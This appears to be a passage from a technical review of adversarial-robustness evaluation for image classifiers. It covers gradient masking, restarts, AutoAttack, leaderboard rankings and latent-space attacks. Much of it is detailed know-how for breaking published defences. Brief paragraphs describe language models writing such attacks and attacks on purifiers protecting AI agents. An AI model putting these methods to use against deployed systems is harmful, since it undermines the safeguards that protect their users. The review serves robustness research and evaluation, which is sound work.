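The attack then takes a step and projects the result, as PGD does. Because it compares points a measurable distance apart, it can detect a slope across a step function whose exact gradient is zero. This takes a lot of computation, and Uesato and colleagues averaged 8,192 estimates per step. SPSA reduced the accuracy under attack of a defence based on JPEG compression from 15% to 0%. In a test on 100 images, it reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to about 10%, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues found by a different method.

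Uesato and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which they did not expect to be obscure. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. This makes the other results more convincing, because it shows that a gradient-free attack does not always give a lower accuracy than PGD.

### An unsuitable loss or an ignored component

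By 2020, researchers proposing a defence almost always tested it with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 defences they examined, using known techniques.

In one of these defences, the network turns an image into a list of features and picks the class whose fixed target point is nearest. The original evaluation converted the distances into probabilities and ran PGD on cross-entropy, which left 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the highest class score was typically near 0 and the rest were near −200, so cross-entropy gave almost no gradient. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't change the classifier's answers, but it lowered accuracy under attack to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and moved the features directly towards each wrong class's target in turn, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

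A loss can also be easy to increase without producing an adversarial example. Another defence trains one detector per class, predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The original attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. An attack can increase this loss by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent because even a perfect search for its maximum may not find an adversarial example. No number of restarts can therefore guarantee success.

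The new attack replaced the original loss with one that raises the score of one wrong class above all the others, and targeted each wrong class in turn. This lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, and a similar change lowered it from 30% to 11% in a second version of the defence. Using ten restarts and twice as many steps then lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

Mixup inference blends the input with other images, classifies each blend and averages the scores. The original adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting images, but it left the blending out of the gradient computation, and the reported accuracy was roughly 57%. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending, and 50 steps lowered accuracy to 43.9%. The same network without the blending scored 42.5%, so almost all of the defence's apparent benefit had disappeared.

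Another defence trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. Its original evaluation used an attack with 10 steps of size ε/10. Tramèr and colleagues improved this attack one change at a time, so the effect of restarts can be compared directly with that of other changes.

| Attack on the ensemble (changes accumulate) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
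| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Boundary-following attack added | 5% |
| Boundary-following attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The original runs could move a pixel by at most ε, half the width of the allowed range. This may explain why, in the published results, starting from the original image often worked better than starting from a random point. Better step settings lowered robust accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the extra PGD runs lowered it by 3. Using more than 250 steps made no difference, but the remaining images were still vulnerable to an attack that starts from a misclassified image far away and follows the decision boundary towards the original. This attack had to be repeated to bring robust accuracy to zero.

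### Searching one linear region at a time

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness using established attacks*, designed a search that does not maximise a loss. A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions, and within each region the class scores are linear functions of the input. Finding the nearest adversarial example inside one region is therefore a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a local optimum there. The enormous number of regions makes the full search difficult.

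The attack begins with training images from several other classes. From each, it searches along the straight line to the test image for a point near the decision boundary. It then samples a random point near the best adversarial example so far, solves the convex problem in that point's region, and keeps the solution if it is closer to the test image. It repeats this for 400 or 500 regions per starting image.

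The largest discrepancy appeared when Croce and colleagues used l2 perturbations to test an MNIST network trained against l-infinity attacks. The table compares this network with one trained against l2 attacks, using 500 images and an l2 budget of 2.

| Attack | Trained against l2 | Trained against l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 run | 69.8% | 81.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 steps | 70.6% | 64.4% |
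| PGD, 10,000 runs | 67.2% | 53.6% |
| Linear-region attack | 68.0% | 3.2% |

The l-infinity network ranks first after a single PGD run. After ten thousand runs it ranks second, but its robustness is still overestimated by at least 50.4 points. If a vulnerable image survives that many runs, the chance that any one run succeeds on it is probably below 0.03%. Repeating the PGD search could hardly have helped on these images, but a different search succeeded after examining at most a few thousand regions.

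PGD's settings may account for part of the gap, because Croce and colleagues always used 40 steps, each a quarter of the budget. The gap also varied between networks. On small CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy under PGD with 10,000 runs was up to 20 points above the best result, but the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack did about as well as the new one. On CIFAR-10 networks with 2.9 million units, the new attack and PGD with 1,000 restarts differed by at most 3 points. On the l2-trained MNIST network, at a budget of 2.5, PGD with 10,000 runs was the stronger attack, reducing robust accuracy to 36.6%, compared with 41.6% for the new attack. The new attack took 150 hours on one GPU for 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 18 hours for 10,000 PGD runs at a single budget.

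### Adapting and combining attacks

In their guide, Carlini and colleagues recommend designing the attack around the defence. They advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, to attack the whole system, and to ask why existing attacks might fail on it.

Besides doubling the number of steps, the guide suggests checking convergence by plotting the attack's success against the number of steps and trying different step sizes.

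Even a converged attack can miss adversarial examples, as PGD did on the ensemble. Carlini and colleagues also advise combining attacks that work differently. PGD from a random start and PGD from the original image are nearly identical, so running both adds little. A gradient-free attack should normally succeed less often than a gradient-based one. If it succeeds on many images where the gradient-based attack failed, the model is probably masking its gradients. However, gradient-free attacks often fail on randomized classifiers. The guide also warns against testing only with the attack used in training.

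"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" describes its own checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient for a thorough evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a defence can be built to stop any given attack without being robust. They argued that no automatic tool could replace an attack designed by hand. Of the 13 defences they attacked, four had also been tested with Croce and Hein's automatic tool, AutoAttack, which only partially succeeded on two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

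Language models have since begun to write such attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of this ability, an attack by Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of one defence, apparently a teaching exercise, from 84.6% to 0.6%. Attacks by three models failed to lower the accuracy of another defence from 80.0%. Current models are much more capable, so these results are weak evidence of what automated attacks can do now.

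### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, masked its gradients, and its robust accuracy collapsed under adaptive attacks. Models that produce more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. At the large budget of 16/255, though, attacks using an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than those using the true one. This is a sign of gradient masking, so the results at that budget are less reliable.

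The substitute gradients in BPDA can weaken an attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that treating a defence as if it returned the image unchanged works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which alter a clean image only slightly. The approximation is much worse for diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure, because they change even clean images considerably.

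Attacks on these purifiers may also stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on web-shop pages for AI agents, using gradients through the full cleaning process. In a check on 20 pages, it extended the attack to 180 steps and added one restart with a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for one purifier and by 15 points (interval 2.5 to 30) for another. The check added the extra steps and the restart together, so it cannot separate their effects.

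### How researchers chose the defences

These cases show that large overestimates occur, but not how large a typical one is. Uesato and colleagues chose most of their defences because they already suspected high obscurity. Tramèr and colleagues selected defences that illustrated different ideas, left out those they expected to fail in the same way, and reported every one they had selected. Reporting them all avoids picking only the successes, but selecting for variety gives a rare type of defence as much weight as a common one. Failed attempts to break a defence are also probably less likely to be published.

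The nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined are the closest to a complete group, although they are all from one conference in one year. Only two, adversarial training and a variant of it, did not mask their gradients, and the new attacks did not undermine the claims made for them.

The size of a drop also depends on how weak the original test was. The guided denoiser fell from 75% to 0% when an attack on the wrong network was replaced by PGD on the right one, so the drop does not show how much a well-designed PGD evaluation would overestimate robustness.

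## Comparisons of many classifiers and their rankings

Attacking hand-picked defences again shows how large an overestimate of robustness can be. Evaluators have to run the same attack on many classifiers and compare the resulting ranking with another to learn how large the overestimate usually is and how often it changes which classifier looks best.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose two evaluations each rank the same n classifiers, and let d be the difference between a classifier's two ranks. Without ties,

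Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

The value is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and near 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose a weak attack swaps the best two of five classifiers and ranks the rest correctly. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so the Spearman correlation with the correct ranking is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With 20 classifiers, the same swap gives 0.998. Both correlations are high even though the wrong classifier is ranked first. If a defence with no robustness moves from last place to first among 20, the other 19 each drop only one place, and the correlation is still 0.71.

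The correlation also ignores the size of the scores, so an attack that overestimates every classifier by 20 points still has a correlation of 1. Reporting the top-ranked classifier also helps, as does reporting how many pairs of classifiers are reversed, out of 300 pairs for 25 classifiers.

### Four attacks instead of many restarts

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators could run one strong test on any classifier without tuning the test. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

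Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. A run starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of its steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it continues from the best point so far, so the large early steps explore the region and the smaller later ones refine what they found.

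One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR loss = −(correct class's score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the three highest scores are 10, 4 and 2, and the correct class has the 10, the DLR loss is −(10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = −0.75. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change this loss, but would make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish.

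The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves the image across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that improve its loss.

AutoAttack runs the cross-entropy attack once per image, and runs a targeted form of the DLR attack and FAB once for each of nine wrong classes. Each of these runs has 100 steps. Square Attack gets one run of 5,000 queries. (In their introduction, Croce and Hein mention five restarts for each gradient-based attack, but the version they describe in detail has the nine targets instead.)

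Their results for 43 classifiers trained against l-infinity attacks show why they preferred using different attacks to repeating the same one. The averages below for the single run and for AutoAttack are calculated from the individual classifiers' scores.

| Attack | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Automatic-step PGD, cross-entropy, 1 run | 55.1% |
| The same attack, 5 restarts | 54.0% |
| Automatic-step PGD, DLR loss, 5 restarts | 48.5% |
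| AutoAttack | 44.6% |

The restarts lowered the average by about 1 point, and changing the loss lowered it by another 5.5 points. Automatic step sizes mattered less. With cross-entropy and five restarts, the fixed-step version that was most often best averaged 54.8%.

Each of the four attacks in AutoAttack gave a much higher robust accuracy than the best single attack on at least one classifier. The gap reached 89 percentage points for the cross-entropy attack, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but never exceeded 12 for the targeted DLR attack. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four on all nine networks. These included the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, where it reduced robust accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for both versions of PGD.

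### Testing published classifiers again

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Of the 49 deterministic classifiers, 48 had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers reported. The median overestimate was 3.9 points, but 13 classifiers had overestimates of more than 10 points, including eight of more than 30.

These drops only approximate the overestimate, because some papers' results came from only part of the test set and AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too. The sample also depends on which researchers had published or agreed to share their models.

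The one exception was a classifier whose designers had tested it with a variant of PGD, using 180 restarts of 200 steps. They reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%, while AutoAttack found 52.84%, a difference of three images in 10,000. On a classifier with useful gradients, many restarts can match a varied set of attacks, though they require much more computation.

Nine further evaluations tested classifiers whose predictions involve randomness. AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy in all nine, and by more than 10 percentage points in seven. Croce and Hein averaged accuracy over five predictions for each adversarial image so that chance errors did not accumulate over repeated attempts.

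The largest group with the same images and budget is 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255. The Spearman correlation between their published scores and AutoAttack's is 0.38, and 96 of the 300 pairs change order. The table shows seven of the classifiers. Its last column gives the miss rate of the single cross-entropy run, calculated with the earlier formula. AutoAttack's result replaces the unknown true value in that formula, so these are minimum miss rates.

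| Training method | Published (rank) | Cross-entropy PGD, 1 run | AutoAttack (rank) | Miss rate of the single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% (1) | 71.4% | 36.5% (17) | 65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% (2) | 69.6% | 26.9% (22) | 65% |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 62.5% (3) | 61.7% | 59.5% (1) | 7% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% (4) | 64.4% | 36.6% (16) | 52% |
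| Local linearisation | 52.8% (13) | 55.7% | 52.8% (5) | 9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.0% (17) | 44.8% | 44.0% (10) | 2% |
| Alternative to softmax cross-entropy, no adversarial training | 31.4% (24) | 89.5% | 0.0% (25) | 96% |

According to the published figures, adversarial interpolation was almost 22 points more robust than standard adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it was more than 7 points less robust.

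The single cross-entropy run ranks the classifiers even less accurately than the published scores do. It has a correlation of 0.17 with AutoAttack and ranks a classifier with no robustness first. The targeted DLR attack, which also belongs to the PGD family, has a correlation of 0.998 and reverses only three pairs of classifiers. Some of that agreement is automatic because AutoAttack includes the DLR attack, but it also includes the cross-entropy run, so inclusion alone does not explain the difference.

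Under AutoAttack, the pre-trained network of Hendrycks and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 54.9% on the full test set. The earlier figure of 52.9%, from 1,000 restarts on 1,000 images, was probably lower partly because of which images were sampled.

### A shared leaderboard

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues turned this kind of test into a public leaderboard. They fix the dataset and the budget, run AutoAttack on each submitted classifier themselves, and require a public paper describing the training method. In 2021 the leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations, 63 of them for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10.

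The benchmark excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers that make randomised predictions, and classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack evaluates such defences reliably. These exclusions make the scores more trustworthy, but also remove many of the classifiers most likely to have an unusual bias. A stable order on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a standard attack would rank a very different defence correctly.

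AutoAttack's results aren't final, either. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed classifier, and a separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved. The software also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because such a drop is a sign of gradient masking.

One defence with this warning, k-winners-take-all, makes the classifier's scores jump abruptly as the input changes. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, which lowered it to 7.4%. The restarts removed a further 11 points, but Square Attack does not need gradients.

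A benchmark can also make attacks look more alike than they are. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the top two attacks on the leaderboard differed by only 0.03 points. Researchers have tested new attacks on this network for years, and Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks overfit it.

### Rankings at other budgets

A ranking can change because an attack erroneously missed adversarial examples, or simply because the evaluator chose a different perturbation budget ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 10 ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images each, using combinations of minimum-norm attacks, which estimate robust accuracy at every ε in one evaluation.

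Scionis and colleagues built the combinations on 17 classifiers, using a selection procedure that repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack, restart or target class gained the most per additional pass through the network. They checked the combinations on the other 13 classifiers.

For l-infinity attacks, the procedure used 8,700 of its 12,000 passes on restarts, so restarts were often the best use of extra computation. But increasing the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 passes lowered robust accuracy at the standard ε by only 0.6 points at most on any of the 13 classifiers.

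The combinations also agreed closely with AutoAttack. At the standard l-infinity budget, ignoring ties, only one pair of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers changed order. The two classifiers differed by one image under AutoAttack and by three under the new combination.

Changing ε had a much larger effect on the rankings. Over the range of ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places under l2 attacks, and all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two under l-infinity attacks. Scionis and colleagues describe AutoAttack's rankings as unstable for this reason, but the rankings from a perfect attack could also change with ε, because one classifier can be more robust than another to small perturbations and less robust to large ones.

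The classifiers were ranked by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, which avoids choosing a single ε. Each area was divided by the area for an imaginary classifier that is as robust on each image as the best real classifier for that image. This gave eight rankings, one for each combination of dataset and distance, and six of them were the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes.

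Scionis and colleagues also propose rejecting a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, since more passes on the new defence can only widen the gap. This does not prove that the new defence is less robust, because both curves are upper bounds and a stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve further. The comparison would be conclusive only with a proven lower bound for the established defence. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that these attacks do not fairly test defences that mask gradients.

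### Rankings under longer attacks

The encoders in *Margin-Drop Coordinates* mostly had no training against attacks, and their rankings changed more. In the full comparison of 42 encoders, scores under a 10-step attack did not predict which encoders would collapse under 200 steps. A further check tested 11 encoders with AutoAttack's automatic-step PGD on cross-entropy. The scores that Huang and colleagues list give a correlation of 0.85 between the rankings at 10 and 100 steps, and eight of the 55 pairs of encoders change order. The most robust encoder stayed first, but ResNet-18 rose from ninth to fifth because it lost only 1.7 points, while a ConvNeXt network lost 27.6 points and fell from fifth to eighth.

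Huang and colleagues also rank 20 encoders by their study's warning sign for collapse under longer attacks. At 10 steps, they report a correlation above 0.97 between the rankings from one and five restarts. This shows that one run is enough to compute the warning sign, but it does not show whether restarts change the encoders' order by robust accuracy.

Durgule looked for signs of robustness in the path of the attack. The study recorded the loss, the direction of the gradient and the step at which the network first made an error, for 3,000 correctly classified clothing images on each of three small networks. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 respectively.

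The average loss rose similarly on the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%, and Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish robust networks from weaker ones. However, the loss curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1 and these accuracies from attacks with ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the two networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so they were about equally robust at the attack strength used for the loss curves.

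The conclusion may still be right, but this comparison does not test it. The results on gradient direction are more useful. They show that a steady gradient direction is a poor guide to which network is more robust. At the first step, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 on the network trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.20 on the other, although the second network was slightly more robust at that budget.

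### Ranking without an attack

GREAT Score, a method by Li, Chen and Ho, avoids the problem of missed adversarial examples because it does not search for them. For each image drawn from a generative model, it subtracts the classifier's highest wrong-class probability from its correct-class probability, counting negative results as zero. The score is the average of these values multiplied by a constant. Li, Chen and Ho interpret it as an average distance within which no attack can succeed.

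Ranking classifiers by the score assumes that the generated images represent the real data, and that a given probability margin means about the same distance to the decision boundary in every classifier. The second assumption is doubtful, because dividing all of a classifier's logits by a positive constant changes its probabilities but not which inputs are adversarial examples.

Croce and colleagues found that most classifiers trained against l-infinity attacks were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their probabilities implied. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 21 percentage points and reached 70 for one classifier, compared with 4 for an ordinary one. Without a correction, a margin-based score could therefore rank an underconfident but robust classifier below a confident but fragile one. Li, Chen and Ho also describe a version that adjusts the score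 to match the results of attacks, but this version again depends on how good the attacks are.

### When classifiers share a bias

As the earlier two-classifier example showed, an attack ranks two classifiers correctly whenever its overestimates of their robustness differ by less than the true gap between them. Rankings should therefore be correct among classifiers whose robustness the attack overestimates by similar amounts.

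Croce and Hein's 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers fit this pattern. Compared with AutoAttack, the single cross-entropy run overestimated the robust accuracy of 16 of them by between 0.7 and 4.1 points, and that of the other nine by between 7.9 and 89.5. Among the 16, it reversed the order of only two of the 120 pairs. This result is partly circular, since choosing classifiers with small errors almost guarantees a good ranking, but the errors do fall into two separate groups.

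Most of the 16 use adversarial training or a close variant, but some of the nine also have names that suggest adversarial training, including bilateral adversarial training. A method's name is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will have its usual bias.

The results of Scionis and colleagues allow a fairer check, because the classifiers can be grouped by the attack used in training rather than by the size of the error. At the standard l2 budget, the 12,000-pass combination gave robust accuracy 0.1 to 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack on 11 of the 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained only against l-infinity attacks. The twelfth already had zero robust accuracy under AutoAttack. On the eight classifiers trained in other ways, the two results differed by at most 0.1 points.

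Three pairs changed order, and each contained one classifier from each training group. AutoAttack's bias thus depended on how the classifiers had been trained. The effect was small, since no final gap exceeded three images.

Huang and colleagues come closest to a controlled test. They compared four robustly trained encoders with ordinary encoders of the same architecture, so the main difference was the training. None of the four robust encoders lost any accuracy when the attack went from 10 steps to 200, but one ordinary encoder, Swin-B, lost 45 points in the main experiment. However, the budget was small for the robust encoders, and their scores for the correct class were far above the level at which the attack could succeed. With a larger budget, the longer attack might have found more errors on them too.

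The rankings may be stable because an attack has a similar bias on classifiers trained in similar ways. This explanation is plausible but untested, since none of these studies trained families of classifiers with increasingly different methods to see whether the bias diverged too. It also has exceptions, since adding logit pairing to adversarial training was enough to reverse a ranking on MNIST. All of these comparisons used attacks that change pixels, so they don't show whether classifiers share a bias when the attack searches a latent space.

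## The latent space study that used 12 restarts

Buzhinsky and colleagues measured the robustness of image classifiers by running PGD on latent codes, and compared the results with robustness to pixel changes. Classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be more robust to latent perturbations, while pixel robustness predicted latent robustness poorly. The researchers warned that missed adversarial examples might have made them rank the classifiers incorrectly, and used 12 restarts to reduce this risk. How far the warning applies depends on what they measured and how they searched.

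### Noise that keeps a code plausible

The study uses a separate generative model for each class in most of its experiments. Codes follow a standard normal distribution, so each number in a code has mean 0 and variance 1. An unlimited attack could push a code far outside this distribution, where the generator may produce nonsense. Buzhinsky and colleagues therefore based their limit on a model of random noise:

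z′ = (z + σn) / √(1 + σ²),

where z is the code, n is a list of independent standard normal numbers and σ is the noise level. (The paper's letter for the noise level is ε, which already stands for the perturbation budget.) Adding the noise raises the variance of each number from 1 to 1 + σ², and the division brings it back to 1. Noisy codes taken together therefore have the same distribution as the originals, however strong the noise. When σ is close to 0 the code hardly changes, and when σ is very large the result is practically a fresh random code.

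The formula amounts to two operations. It shrinks the code to z₁ = z/√(1 + σ²) and then adds a random change δ. The attack keeps the shrinking but replaces the random change with the most harmful one it can find. Under the noise model, the likelihood of δ depends only on its length, so a limit on how unlikely the change may be is also a limit on how long it may be. The study uses a scaled length,

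‖δ‖ₛ = ‖δ‖₂ / √k,

where k is the number of entries in the code. A typical code then has a scaled length of about 1, whatever its dimension.

The code shrinks by 10.6% at σ = 0.5 and by 29.3% at σ = 1. The measured distance leaves this movement out. For a code of scaled length 1, shrinking moves it by 0.106 or 0.293, which is more than the attack's budget of 0.1 for photographs of faces and scenes. The study therefore measured robustness around a softened version of each image, closer to an average member of its class. Buzhinsky and colleagues report that these versions looked similar to the originals.

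### Four measures of latent robustness

To attack an image of class y, PGD minimises the objective

O(δ) = s(x, y) − the highest s(x, j) among the other classes j, where x = G(z₁ + δ).

O(δ) is the margin loss from earlier with its sign reversed, so a negative value means an error. The distance for one code is the smallest ‖δ‖ₛ that makes O(δ) negative. The study summarises these distances in four ways, which differ in where the codes come from and whether the study counts images or averages distances.

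| | Images generated from random codes | Reconstructions of real images |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images with no adversarial example within the budget ε | LAGA (latent adversarial generation accuracy) | LARA (latent adversarial reconstruction accuracy) |
| Average distance to the nearest adversarial example | LAGS (latent adversarial generation severity) | LARS (latent adversarial reconstruction severity) |

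LAGA and LARA are latent versions of robust accuracy, and LAGS and LARS are latent versions of adversarial severity. For all four, higher values mean more robustness.

As an example, take a code with only four numbers, z = (1, −1, 0.5, 1.5), and σ = 0.5. Dividing by √1.25 gives z₁ = (0.89, −0.89, 0.45, 1.34). Suppose that near this point the objective is

O(δ) = 0.3 − 1.2δ₁ − 1.6δ₂.

The classifier is right at δ = 0 because the objective is positive (0.3). The objective falls fastest along (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), dropping by 2 per unit of length. It reaches zero at a length of 0.15, where δ = (0.09, 0.12, 0, 0), and the classifier is wrong just beyond that point. Dividing the length by √4 = 2 gives a scaled distance of 0.075. This image therefore counts as vulnerable in LARA at a budget of 0.1 and contributes 0.075 to the average in LARS. If the classifier had already been wrong at z₁, the distance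 would have been 0.

### Two ways of searching

For LAGA and LARA, PGD searches a ball of fixed size. Each run starts from a random perturbation inside the ball and stops at the first error or after a set number of steps. The step size is large enough for a run to reach the edge of the ball from any point inside it. These restarts work like the independent restarts described earlier.

LAGS and LARS require the smallest adversarial perturbation, so the budget is not known beforehand. Buzhinsky and colleagues start the search at δ = 0 with small steps and a very large budget of 2.5, and record the length of the first adversarial perturbation it finds. They then restart from a different point, confine the search to a ball whose radius is that length, and reduce the step size in the same proportion. Whenever a restart finds a shorter adversarial perturbation, they shrink the ball again.

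The study used the same chained procedure to measure adversarial severity in input space, with 15 runs per image. Each run started at a random point and took 50 steps, each 0.05 times the current radius. A run could therefore travel 2.5 times the radius, more than enough to cross the ball.

The study also tried DeepFool, an attack that calculates the size of each step it takes towards the decision boundary, but it often diverged in the latent space. Limiting the size of its gradients made it converge again, though often more slowly than usual. The published results use only PGD, so they lack the check that a different kind of attack would provide.

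### Why chained restarts are not independent

The two-dimensional example from the start of the report can show how a chain works. In it, a run that starts from the original input, as the first run in the latent search does, finds an adversarial example about 1.5 away, towards the lower left, although the nearest ones are about 0.75 away, towards the upper right.

The next run starts at a random point in a square that extends 1.5 in each direction. From 32% of this square, PGD climbs to the upper right and finds a closer example. If it finds one at 0.9, the following run starts in a smaller square, and its chance of reaching the upper right is 22%. After a success at 0.8, the chance is 20%. Because the per-run success probability changes every time the search succeeds, (1 − p)ᴿ with a single value of p no longer gives the chance that the whole search fails.

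Chaining is clearly better for measuring distance, because any new adversarial example it finds is at least as close as the best one so far. Independent runs with a budget of 2.5 could keep finding examples that are farther away.

But the length of a chain is a weaker measure of how thorough the search was, because only the runs after the last improvement searched the final ball. If the ninth of twelve runs made the last improvement, the three failures that followed rule out only per-run success probabilities above 63% at the 95% level. If the first run made it, the eleven failures that followed would lower that limit to 24%, close to the 22% for twelve independent failures.

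When starting points are spread uniformly through a ball in 511 dimensions, the size of the codes for faces and scenes, 99.4% of them lie in the outer 1% of its radius. Almost every restart therefore begins about as far from the original code as the limit allows, and ends noticeably closer only if its path turns inwards before it reaches an error. A run from the centre begins much closer to the nearest examples but always follows the same path, so the two kinds of start can make different mistakes.

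### The images and the classifiers

The main experiments covered three tasks: recognising the ten MNIST digits, labelling CelebA face photographs as female or male, and distinguishing bedrooms from outdoor churches in LSUN images. For the digits, the study used the generators of generative adversarial networks, which are trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. These generators had no encoder, so the study found each real digit's code by gradient descent with four restarts. For faces and scenes, it used PIONEER, a model whose encoder and generator are trained together.

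For each task, Buzhinsky and colleagues trained 15 small convolutional networks, in five groups of three:

- Undertrained networks had a single round of training, on 100,000 images.
- Plain networks continued from there for up to seven more rounds.
- Augmented networks saw images with small shifts, colour changes and missing patches.
- Noise-trained networks saw images with clearly visible random noise in the pixels.
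- Networks in the last group had both augmentation and noise.

Noise training was a faster substitute for adversarial training with PGD. It increased robustness to pixel attacks, but the results cannot show how networks trained directly on adversarial examples would rank.

Each robustness estimate used 600 images, and the table gives averages over the three networks in a group at σ = 0.5. Pixel severity is the average l2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. The budget for LAGA and LARA was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other tasks.

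| Task and group | Accuracy | Pixel severity | LAGS | LARS | LAGA | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | | |
| Undertrained | 98.0% | 0.0680 | 0.297 | 0.302 | 39.6% | 40.6% |
| Plain | 99.1% | 0.0747 | 0.327 | 0.339 | 45.4% | 47.3% |
| Augmented | 98.8% | 0.1152 | 0.341 | 0.347 | 43.8% | 45.4% |
| Noise-trained | 98.9% | 0.1666 | 0.325 | 0.336 | 40.7% | 43.4% |
| Both | 98.3% | 0.1696 | 0.339 | 0.342 | 37.9% | 40.3% |
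| **CelebA** | | | | | | |
| Undertrained | 94.3% | 0.0023 | 0.050 | 0.070 | 10.0% | 22.0% |
| Plain | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 16.7% | 33.8% |
| Augmented | 96.3% | 0.0029 | 0.064 | 0.090 | 17.1% | 30.4% |
| Noise-trained | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 9.3% | 26.6% |
| Both | 94.8% | 0.0128 | 0.057 | 0.082 | 7.6% | 24.2% |
| **LSUN** | | | | | | |
| Undertrained | 93.9% | 0.0017 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 18.4% | 31.7% |
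| Plain | 98.4% | 0.0023 | 0.056 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 44.4% |
| Augmented | 97.4% | 0.0036 | 0.063 | 0.099 | 26.2% | 41.5% |
| Noise-trained | 92.8% | 0.0140 | 0.058 | 0.103 | 7.3% | 37.6% |
| Both | 93.6% | 0.0149 | 0.057 | 0.094 | 9.2% | 32.2% |

Pixel severity ranks the five groups in the same order on all three tasks, with the plain group fourth. LARA ranks the plain group first on every task, including at σ = 1. The gaps in pixel severity are large. On LSUN, the noise-trained group is ahead of the plain group by a factor of six, so search errors are unlikely to have reversed their order. The latent distances differ much less.

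### Accuracy, pixel robustness and latent robustness

Buzhinsky and colleagues found a positive association between ordinary accuracy and all four latent measures. They also found that pixel severity had a small positive correlation with LAGS and LARS but a negative one with LAGA and LARA. Their plots combine CelebA and LSUN. Separate Spearman correlations, calculated from the group averages above, vary considerably with the measure and the task.

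| Latent measure | Accuracy: MNIST | CelebA | LSUN | Pixel severity: MNIST | CelebA | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAGS | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| LARS | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| LAGA | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| LARA | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

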